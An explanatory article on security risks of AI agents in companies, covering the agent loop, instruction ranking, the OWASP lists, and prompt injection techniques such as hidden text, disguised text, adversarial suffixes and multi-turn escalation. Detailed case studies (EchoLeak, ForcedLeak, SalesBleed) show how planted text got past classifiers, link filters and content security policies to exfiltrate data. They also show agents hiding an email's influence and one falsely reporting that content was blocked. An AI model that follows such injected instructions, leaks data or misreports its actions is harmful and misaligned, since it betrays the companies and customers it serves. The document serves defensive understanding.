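# Security risks of generative AI agents in companies and customer service

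## What a company's AI agent consists of and who can attack it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort mail, search records, write code and make payments. The damage a chatbot without tools can do is mostly limited to revealing what it has read or writing something embarrassing. An agent can also send the customer file to a stranger, refund money the company does not owe or delete a database. Its security therefore depends on its tools, its permissions and the text it reads, as well as on the model.

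### The agent loop

An online shop might have a support agent on its website with four tools, which let it read orders, issue refunds, change the email address on a customer's account and send email. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and she wants her money back.

The software puts other text before that message. The system prompt comes first, and in it the company tells the model its role, rules and available tools. The software may then run a retrieval step, searching company documents or records and adding what it finds, in this case the returns policy. Together with the customer's message, these pieces form the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output, whatever its source.

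The model now produces either a reply, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that software executes. Here it requests the customer's recent orders. The model has no direct connection to the database, so the shop's software runs the query, adds the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. On the second pass the model finds the lamp and calls the refund tool. On the third it reads the confirmation and writes to the customer. If she answers, a new turn begins with the whole exchange still in the context.

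*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single turn can run to hundreds of tool calls. Each prompt normally contains the previous one in full, with new material added at the end. This saves computation, but it also means that a hostile sentence in one tool result stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the conversation grows too long and the software replaces it with a shorter version. Codex has a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but it covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to external tools and data, have to enforce their own limits.

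By the time the shop's agent pays the refund, its context contains text from several authors, and the shop wants the agent to follow instructions from only some of them.

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | May it give orders? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers | Yes |
| Tool descriptions | The shop, or the supplier of a bought-in tool | No, they only explain how to call the tool |
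| User message | The customer | Yes, within the shop's rules and for her own account |
| Retrieved text | Shop staff (the returns policy) or earlier customers (old support tickets) | No, it supplies facts |
| Model output, including tool calls | The model | No, the software can refuse a call |
| Tool result | The shop's database, including fields that customers filled in | No |
| Next turn | All of the above, plus the customer's new message | Each part keeps the standing it had |

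The right-hand column describes what the shop wants, but the loop alone does not enforce it. A model reads the context as one stream of text, so it can treat data as instructions. Developers therefore label each part with a role and train the model to rank the roles. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the company's order, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user, tool. A shop that built on OpenAI's models would normally write as the developer. The model should ignore any commands inside tool results.

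The model learns this ranking in training and sometimes fails to follow it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Mini, one of its smaller models, extra training on conflicting instructions. Its score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95 (1 is perfect), but its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. A permission check in ordinary code, by contrast, returns the same result however the customer words the request.

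Most attacks on agents exploit that difference. In a prompt injection, text from someone without authority reaches the model, and the model follows it as an instruction. The injection is direct when the person talking to the agent types it, and indirect when the attacker places it in material the agent later reads, such as an email, form, web page or tool result. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes jailbreaking as a possible form or goal of prompt injection. It also points out that, in an agent with tools, a jailbreak that would draw forbidden text from a chatbot can become a command to read, write or send data.

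### Three kinds of deployment

An employee's assistant reads that person's mail and files, usually with the same access rights. The company trusts the employee who instructs the assistant, but it cannot trust the contents of the mailbox because anyone can send email to it. If the assistant reads a hostile email while preparing a routine summary, the result can be a zero-click attack, which requires no action from the victim beyond normal use of the system. The attacker often wants exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the organisation.

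The person typing to a customer-facing agent is a stranger and may be the attacker. For example, a shop's agent might be able to open any order, while each customer should see only their own. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to use its authority on their behalf.

A background agent starts when an event occurs, such as an invoice arriving or someone submitting a form, and nobody watches it work. In Codex, the last message of a turn returns control to a user, who can review the work and object. A background agent's last message may only be written to a log file, and the company may not discover a wrong payment until it reconciles its accounts. An outsider who can trigger the event also chooses when the agent starts and what text it starts with.

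The same software can change from one kind of agent to another. The shop's agent is customer-facing while it chats on the website. If the shop later lets it answer the support mailbox overnight, it becomes a background agent with the same four tools, and any incoming email can start it.

### What the support agent's tools can cost

The damage from a wrong tool call depends on the tool far more than on the reason for the error.

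- Reading orders: a mistake shows one customer another's name, address and purchases. An attacker would repeat the lookup across as many accounts as the tool allows.
- Issuing refunds: a mistake pays the wrong person or pays twice. An attacker collects money for goods that arrived intact, or for orders that were never theirs. The loss per call is the price of one order if the refund tool checks the amount, and has no clear ceiling if the tool accepts any figure the model supplies.
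- Changing an email address: a mistake locks a customer out and sends her order messages to a stranger. For an attacker this is probably the most valuable of the four, since whoever controls the address can usually reset the password and take over the account.
- Sending mail: a mistake discloses one message to the wrong recipient. An attacker gains a channel for exfiltration, and also a way to send fraudulent messages from the shop's genuine address.

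Two tools together can do more harm than either could alone. An agent that can read orders but not send messages can leak records only through the chat. If it can also send email, it can leak them without their appearing in any conversation. The oldest remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. A shop that follows this rule would ask whether an agent that handles broken lamps needs to be able to change email addresses.

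### Who or what causes the harm

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties of a system it damages, and Natanzi and Tang adapt these properties to language models. Confidentiality means that no unauthorised person learns customer data, credentials or hidden instructions. Integrity means that the model's behaviour, the retrieved text, the arguments of tool calls, the logs and any stored memory are correct. Availability means that the service keeps running at a cost the company can afford. Natanzi and Tang add further objectives, including agency control, which means that the model must not exceed what the user intended, what its tools permit or what the organisation's policy allows. For example, an agent would violate agency control if it issued a refund that the refund tool permits but shop policy forbids.

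An outside sender has no account and no conversation with the agent, but can still attack it through indirect injection, by writing to the support mailbox or leaving text on a web page that the agent may retrieve. If the agent has tools to read data and send messages, this threatens confidentiality first. A customer can use direct injection or simply lie persuasively. She may want someone else's address or a refund she is not owed, which loses the shop money and damages the integrity of its records.

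A tool supplier is in a stronger position than either. If the shop buys a parcel-tracking tool, the supplier writes the description that the model reads, returns the results that enter the context and receives whatever data the agent sends. A dishonest supplier, or an honest one whose systems an attacker has broken into, can therefore harm all three properties. Insiders can reach the context directly. According to Natanzi and Tang, they have access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions and deployment settings, so an employee could rewrite the refund rules in the system prompt or copy customer conversations out of the logs. Attackers also combine positions. In one sequence that Natanzi and Tang describe, an attacker begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for the agent to retrieve it and then uses the agent's changed behaviour to gain more access.

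Some harm has no attacker behind it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classes threats that arise from flaws within the agent as "endogenous". The agent misperceives its input, loses track of the context, reasons badly or fails while executing an action. The shop's agent might confuse two orders and refund the more expensive one. It might also retry a failed lookup endlessly, which is a loss of availability and can run up the same bill as an attack. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations in the background.

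### The OWASP lists

Security teams use two lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, as a shared vocabulary. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models. OWASP (2025) added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December, and a company with a support agent needs both lists. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the first list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the second treats it as an actor with tools and memory.

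The agentic list has ten categories, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises in a line each. Applied to the shop, and to what it might add later, they look like this:

| Category | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text in an email turns the agent from a complaint to mailing out order records |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a working refund tool on an order that does not qualify |
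| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent answers a customer with a staff login that opens every account |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An update to the parcel-tracking tool brings in hostile instructions |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes a script and runs it on the shop's server without isolation |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A false refund rule enters the agent's stored notes and shapes later chats |
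| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged message from the "warehouse agent" confirms a return that never arrived |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's wrong stock figure leads a second to cancel orders and a third to refund them |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A manager approves a large refund because the agent's explanation reads well |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts against the shop's interests while its reports look normal |

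The order of the categories reflects expert judgement. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and a board with members from organisations such as the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the result. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists a named incident for six of the ten categories. These incidents prove that such failures can happen, but not how often they do, because nobody has counted the agents that ran without trouble.

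A new edition of the LLM list came out in August 2026. Its ten entries, in order, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the indexes that many retrieval systems search), and improper output handling. Hidden context exposure replaces an older entry on leaked system prompts and also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. Invicti quotes the advice to treat nothing in the context as a secret.

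Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes it mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The agentic list's matching principle, "least agency", extends least privilege from access to autonomy, so an agent should decide alone only what its task requires. In the ReversingLabs article, Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objected that an AI system with less agency is also less able to find and repair its own weaknesses. That may hold for an agent that maintains software, but it is hard to see how the extra agency would help a shop whose agent can pay out money.

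For this edition, the project checked its experts' judgments against recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote still made up three-quarters of each ranking and the incidents one-quarter. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten by incident count alone. The project attributes this to teams defending hard against injection, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it. Victims may also fail to notice an injection or prefer not to publish one, and attackers may so far have found easier methods. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, perhaps because a wrong answer does more damage once it triggers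 a tool call.

To find out how likely an attack on its agent is to work, a company needs to test it. The common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. A low rate against a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence that the agent is secure, because a real attacker can change the wording until something works. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence they face, are a harder test.

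## How adversarial prompts take control of an agent

Each time the shop's software calls the model, it sends the whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model calculates a likely next token from everything before it, adds that token to the sequence and repeats. Prompt injection works because nothing in this calculation ensures that the model follows only the instructions in the shop's part of the sequence.

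### Why labels do not stop it

The role labels on each part of the context do not change this, because they also reach the model as tokens. No separate program checks that the model follows the ranking it learned in training, and an attacker who finds wording unlike the training examples may still succeed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls this a basic weakness of current models.

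An experiment with coding agents shows how much a model's response depends on things other than authority. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, kept the hostile text exactly the same and changed only where the agent came across it. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded in 8.9% of trials when the text was in a static debugging file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when it came back as an error message in response to something the agent had just done. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 97.8%.

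None of the three sources had the authority to order the action, so an enforced rule about who may order actions would have blocked all of them. The error message probably worked best because coding agents usually respond to an error by following the advice in the message. The percentages come from a controlled setting and are little help in estimating the risk to a shop, but a support agent is in a similar position whenever a payment tool returns an error with advice on how to fix it.

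### A formal description

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection in terms of two tasks. The target task, which the company or user wants done, has an instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The software joins these (written ⊕) and passes them to the model f, so the normal output is f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ). The injected task, which the attacker wants done, has its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ.

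The attacker cannot edit the company's instruction, only the data. An attack is therefore a method A that turns the original data into compromised data:

x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

The model now receives sᵗ ⊕ x̃, and the attack succeeds if the application carries out the injected task instead of the target task. If the shop lets its agent answer the support mailbox overnight, the parts could look like this:

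| Part | At the shop |
|---|---|
| Target instruction sᵗ | The system prompt, which tells the agent to answer emails according to the returns policy |
| Target data xᵗ | A complaint about a broken lamp |
| Injected instruction sᵉ | Change the email address on an account |
| Injected data xᵉ | Another customer's account details and the attacker's address |
| Compromised data x̃ | The complaint with the address change worked into it |

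In the simplest method, the attacker adds the injected task to the end of the data. Attackers can also insert characters that suggest a new section, tell the model to disregard what came before, or supply a fake answer so that the original task looks finished. Liu and colleagues tested four such methods and a combination of them on ten models and seven tasks. The combination worked best. They assumed an attacker who knows neither the system prompt nor which model the application uses, so keeping those details secret is weak protection.

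The definition fits agents less well than it fits the applications in that study, which process one piece of data, such as a CV, and return an answer. Each tool result adds new data to an agent's context, so an injection can arrive at the fifth step of a task that began with harmless text. A real attacker may also want the agent to complete the target task, because if the shop's agent changes the address and then writes a helpful reply about the lamp, nobody has a reason to check the log.

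A customer service agent cannot treat every request in an email as suspect, as CV-screening software can with requests in a CV. Its job includes acting on customers' requests, such as those for refunds. Whether it should act on a request depends on who sent it and whose account it concerns, and the agent cannot establish either from the wording of the email.

### Direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaks and leaked prompts

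These attacks often use similar wording, but they involve different people and break different rules.

| Attack | Who attacks | Who is harmed | Which rule is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The person talking to the agent | The company, or customers whose records the agent can open | The company's limits on what that person may have the agent do |
| Indirect injection | Someone who wrote material that the agent reads | The user or company whose authority the agent holds | Outside material may supply facts but not orders |
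| Jailbreak | Usually the user | People whom the forbidden output could hurt, and the company's reputation | The developer's limits on what the model may produce |
| System-prompt leakage | Usually the user, sometimes the author of injected text | The company | Hidden instructions stay hidden |

Whether an injection is direct or indirect affects what a company can do afterwards. The company can close the account of a customer who attacks the agent directly, but after an indirect injection, the person using the agent is typically a victim, and the attacker may not have an account. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a case between the two, in which an attacker's website inserts a malicious prompt into text that visitors copy. An employee who pastes that text into a chatbot unknowingly delivers the attack, and a log would list the employee as the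 prompt's author.

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the company put in it. Natanzi and Tang rate leaking general guidance on behaviour as minor, and leaking credentials, private data or security rules as serious. If the shop's prompt includes a rule that refunds below a certain sum need no photograph, a fraudster who reads it knows to keep claims below that sum.

### From goal hijacking to indirect injection

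The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That year, Perez and Ribeiro demonstrated two attacks on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and on applications built with it. Goal hijacking replaces the application's intended task with the attacker's text, and prompt leaking gets the application to print its hidden instructions. The attacker typed the text into the application, and Greshake and colleagues point out that people at this stage were mostly attacking their own session with a model.

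Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could reach other people's sessions without interacting with the model directly. They attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot, which had a browser sidebar that could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on a page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. The researchers also attacked code-completion tools, as well as GPT-4 applications they had built themselves.

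The 2023 paper "Not What You've Signed Up For" distinguishes passive delivery, where an attacker leaves text on a website or in a code repository for a system to retrieve, from active delivery, such as emailing someone whose assistant will process the message. It describes how an assistant could read a hostile email, look up private data and send it out. Researchers later demonstrated a related attack, EchoLeak, that leaked data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The paper also warns that an agent could copy injected text into its memory, where it would remain after the session ended.

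In the paper's tests, the attacker could often give the model a goal without spelling out the steps. The model could then hold a persuasive conversation or run searches to reach that goal, so a more capable model may also be more useful to an attacker who gains control of it. The paper demonstrates these attacks with worked examples but does not measure how often they succeeded.

### The main techniques

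Hostile text has to get past any people and filters on its way to the agent, and then the model has to act on it. Text that resembles ordinary business content is more likely to get through and to be acted on. For the shop, it might look like a courier's note about correcting an address, with no suspicious phrase for a filter to catch. Fu and colleagues found that two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, resisted several attacks that contained openly dangerous commands. When the researchers reworded those attacks as higher-level diagnostic advice, the attacks regained much of their success.

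Other attacks claim authority by posing as a message from an administrator, a security update or a compliance test. The model cannot check who wrote the text. An employee can call the supposed sender, but an agent can verify the sender only if the company has built a way to do so. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed injections it found on live websites in 2026. It classed 85.2% of the persuasion and evasion methods as social engineering, which includes false authority, urgency and role-play.

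Hidden text exploits the difference between what a person sees on a page and what software reads in its source. Attackers shrink the text until it is invisible, match its colour to the background, move it off the screen or place it in comments and metadata. However, the most frequent delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, was plain visible text, sometimes in a page footer that few visitors read.

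Attackers can disguise hostile text to get it past filters. They can replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, insert invisible characters, split a sentence across several parts of a page or convert it into a standard code such as Base64. A filter that searches for known phrases misses the disguised text, but a capable model can often reconstruct its meaning. Some pages assemble the hostile text only after a delay, when an initial scan has probably finished. Unit 42 found one scam page with 24 separate injection attempts, which increased the chance that one would get through. If the model accepts images, attackers can also put the words into an image to get past a filter that reads only text.

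A customer who talks to an agent directly can move in small steps from questions it should answer to a request it should refuse. Each reply stays in the context, so by the tenth message the model is continuing a conversation in which the agent has already granted several exceptions. A filter that checks messages one at a time may flag none of them.

Attackers can also use a program to search for effective wording. It submits many variants of a prompt, scores the responses, keeps the variants that came closest to the goal and alters them again. Natanzi and Tang list one product of such searches, the adversarial suffix. This is a string, possibly meaningless to a person, that is added to a request to make the model more likely to comply. Attackers can tune the suffix on one model and try it on another, so they may not need many attempts against the company's own agent.

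### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers dealt with a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a form field such as "surname". A badly written website pastes the fragment into a query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. By then the database has already fixed the command, so nothing typed as a surname can change it.

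In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argues that language models do not inherently distinguish commands from data. Databases are designed to treat the two differently, but a language model only predicts the next token. Detectors, special training and labels that mark text as data all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Blocking known phrases is a particularly poor defence because an attacker can always rephrase.

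He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which in his view programmers cannot repair as they can an ordinary confused deputy. A company should therefore make attacks less likely, limit the damage they can do, and not use a model where it could not accept the remaining risk.

The inference from "no built-in distinction" to "perhaps never fixed" is open to challenge, because training can teach a model a distinction that its architecture lacks. OpenAI's work on ranking instructions improved some scores considerably. But tests of a trained model measure its failure rate only on the attacks that testers tried, while a parameterised query guarantees the distinction for every input. Even a low failure rate matters when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If an agent wrongly followed one hostile email in a thousand, and each attempt were independent, an attacker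 who sent a thousand emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

System designers have a stronger defense, because they can put the boundary outside the model. Fu and colleagues cite CaMeL, a design that separates data flow from control flow so that untrusted text does not determine what the agent does next. David C recommends such designs. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the shop's agent would lose access to other customers' accounts while it read a stranger's email.

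Ordinary code can enforce such a limit whatever the email contains, which protects tool calls almost as well as parameterised queries protect databases. It does not protect the text the model writes, so a hostile email could still distort a summary that a manager relies on, even if the agent makes no forbidden tool calls.

The two positions are therefore closer than they look, since the designers are containing a flaw that David C says will remain. Google, which sells AI assistants for mail and documents, holds a similar view. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) proposes layering several defences, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

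### Criminal use in 2026

Threat-intelligence teams have found many attempts at indirect injection on the open web. Google researchers ran the broadest search, scanning Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. They first searched for phrases typical of injections, but many of the matches were articles about prompt injection. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place, and reviewed the results by hand.

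The genuine injections were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data, and some told the agent to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the rise could be from a very small base. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for typical phrases will miss injections that imitate routine business content.

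Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found attacks including attempts to delete files, obtain a secret key and send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint takes the use of the same templates on several domains as a sign of organised tooling, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

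The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 also lists a hidden instruction to pay $5,000 through PayPal, and both Unit 42 and Forcepoint report a donation link in a page's metadata. The two teams may well have found the same pages, so adding their findings together could overstate the number of attackers.

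There is much less evidence of actual losses. The scam page with 24 injections advertised "military glasses", and its hidden text was meant to convince an AI reviewer that the ad had already been approved. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case where this kind of attack worked on an ad-checking system in use.

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a malicious site that the security company Zscaler found. The site offered a fake software library and contained hidden instructions for agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave a test agent payment tools and ran it with 26 models, and the agent paid when running on four of them. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent was deceived, because the site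 also asked human visitors for money.

Some companies may have lost money despite these findings. A web scan can detect adversarial prompts, but only the affected company's logs could confirm whether an agent followed them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) offers another explanation for the lack of confirmed cases: criminals still do well by deceiving people and have little reason to change their methods.

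Proofpoint, an email-security company, found sellers on criminal forums advertising tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections, at prices from about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that agents would process the text in one of the PDF samples as its maker intended. The calendar tool disguises its instructions as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the recipient's calendar before anyone had accepted it, so an assistant asked to summarise the day's meetings could read it.

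## How a hijacked assistant leaks company data

When an assistant follows instructions hidden in an email, the attacker can steal data only if the assistant also reads something valuable and the data can leave the company's systems. The assistant's reply goes to the employee inside those systems, where the attacker can see neither the reply nor the files it came from.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", set out the conditions for such a theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

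- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a means of communicating externally that could carry the data away.

Each of these permissions looks harmless to the person who approves it. Suppose the online shop buys an assistant for its office staff. A manager lets it read customer records, knowing that the staff can already open them. Reading incoming mail is part of an assistant's job, and the staff already do it without trouble. Showing images in replies seems to affect only the layout. Three people may make these decisions months apart, without any of them realizing that the combination lets a stranger's email make the assistant send customer records to an outside server.

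MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, which makes it easy to assemble the combination by accident. Sometimes a single tool is enough. Willison's example is the official MCP server for GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. The server could read public issue reports, which anyone can write. It could also read private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could carry the private material out.

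Removing any of the three parts prevents this kind of theft, though not every kind of harm. An attacker who wants an undeserved refund needs only an assistant that reads untrusted text and has a payment tool. Removing a part is also harder than it looks. A company's own database counts as untrusted content if customers typed some of it. Willison calls the possible ways to send data out "almost limitless", since any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show a link can be used.

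Willison says an attacker can "easily" exploit the combination, but the two best-documented targets, Microsoft's Copilot and Salesforce's Agentforce, both had several safeguards.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. It answers an employee's questions using the mail and files that the employee is allowed to open. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, discovered that an outsider could extract some of this material by sending the employee a single email. The flaw, called EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* and identify the safeguard that failed at each stage.

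The data left in the address of an image. A chat reply contains only the image's address, which the browser requests when the reply appears on screen, without waiting for a click. The server receives the whole address, including any text added to it. If a model writes an image address that ends with the price of a planned acquisition, the price will appear in the server's log moments later. The image does not have to exist, and the employee would see at most a broken picture.

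**Retrieval.** The attacker's email had no attachment or malware, so ordinary mail filters were unlikely to stop it. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that caused the retrieval step to select it. To make this likely, the researchers divided the email into sections that looked like guides to common workplace topics, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, and put the attack instructions in each one (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*). Copilot then placed the outsider's text in the same context as internal documents. Reddy and Gujral class this as a failure of least privilege, because external content should not have entered a context that held confidential files.

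Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, to detect injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI, so the text read like an ordinary request from a colleague.

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the researchers had it put the data in a link. A filter removed links to external sites from Copilot's replies, but it recognised only the more common of the two ways to write a link in Markdown, the simple notation Copilot uses to format text. The common form puts the address directly after the link text. The researchers used the other form, which puts the address on a separate line and refers to it by a label. At this stage, the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link.

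Copilot also blocked external images written in the common form but missed those with the address on a separate line. Browsers load images automatically, so the attack no longer needed a click.

Microsoft had another barrier, a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may load material from. The policy did not list the attacker's domain, but it did list a Microsoft Teams domain where a preview service would fetch any web address passed to it. The researchers had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this service and contained the attacker's address, with the stolen text at the end. The browser allowed the request because it went to Microsoft, and the preview service then sent the stolen text on to the attacker.

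The email also included a request, supposedly for compliance reasons, that its recipient never mention it. Copilot therefore did not cite the email as a source, and the employee had no sign that an outsider's message had influenced the answer.

Nothing in this sequence broke an access rule, because the employee was allowed to read the files and Copilot was allowed to read them on her behalf. Aim Labs called the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside makes the model use more sensitive parts of its context. Willison sees no need for the new term because he considers this ordinary prompt injection.

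Layered defences are strongest when an attacker has to get past all the layers in one attempt, without testing them first. Aim Labs could work on them one at a time, and it looked at a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, before choosing Teams. A criminal with a Copilot subscription could have experimented in the same way. The layers still gave some protection, because without the Teams relay the attacker would have had to persuade someone to click.

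The repair took about four months:

- **January 2025:** Aim Labs built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft.
- **April:** Microsoft made its first, partial repairs.
- **May:** Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers, so customers did not need to do anything.
- **11 June:** The official advisory came out, and Aim Labs published its research.

Microsoft said it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw in the wild. It was probably better placed than its customers to look for misuse, since the last step passed through its own Teams service, but its statement cannot be more reliable than the records Teams kept.

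Earlier attacks cast doubt on Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. On the day EchoLeak was published, Willison described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, traces the image technique to June 2023, when researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Bing's chatbot. At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, Zenity's Michael Bargury also showed Copilot leaking data. EchoLeak added a complete attack chain that defeated every barrier Microsoft had placed in its way and needed no click.

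### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep records of customers, sales and leads (possible customers). One standard feature, Web-to-Lead, puts a form on a company's public website and saves whatever a visitor types as a new lead. An odd sentence in the description field is a nuisance if only people read it. It is a more serious problem if the company uses Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, because the agents read the same field and can also search the rest of the CRM.

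The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma Security discovered the first of two attacks through this form and told Salesforce about it on 28 July 2025. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak and gave it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. It affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

The attacker submitted the form with instructions in the description. Later, an employee asked Agentforce a routine question about the new lead, and the agent carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's. Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, quotes the researchers' text, a short numbered list of questions. One was how many leads there were. Another was what colour two paints make when mixed, presumably to check whether the agent would answer questions unrelated to sales. These were followed by requests for the leads' email addresses and for a preview image whose web address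 contained them.

As in EchoLeak, a content security policy should have blocked the image. But Salesforce's list of allowed domains still included one whose registration had expired. Anyone could register that domain and receive requests that the browser would allow. The list was presumably safe when Salesforce wrote it and became unsafe when the registration lapsed.

Salesforce first corrected the list. It also began enforcing a control called Trusted URLs in Agentforce and its Einstein AI products on 8 September 2025, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that this control removes any web address outside the company's approved list from an agent's reply before it appears on screen. It covers links, images and addresses hidden in a page's formatting code. Unlike a classifier, the check does not depend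 on the attacker's wording.

Trusted URLs blocked one way for data to leave. A stranger could still put text into the CRM through the form, and the agent could still follow that text as an instruction and search other records. Preventing leaks now depended on the URL check finding every dangerous address.

On 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed three more flaws in Agentforce, together called SalesBleed, which it had reported to Salesforce on 1 June. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack that began like ForcedLeak, with hidden instructions in a Web-to-Lead form. The data then left through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the server behind a name.

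A DNS leak works because a browser has to look up a server's name before it can contact the server. If the attacker owns a domain, a lookup for a name on that domain can reach a directory server that the attacker controls. The agent puts the stolen text in the part of the name that would normally identify a machine on the domain. The lookup then delivers the text to the attacker, even if the browser never requests an image.

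Trusted URLs should have removed the address. The Russian-language report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the check mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, so an address that should have failed could pass. Antipov describes an ordinary image request to the attacker's server, while Poireault describes a DNS lookup. The two accounts are compatible because loading an image from a new server normally involves a lookup followed by a request.

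After leaking the data, Agentforce could also tell the employee that a security policy had blocked the content. A company that relied on that message would have recorded the attack as blocked. It would have had to examine its outgoing network traffic to find the leak.

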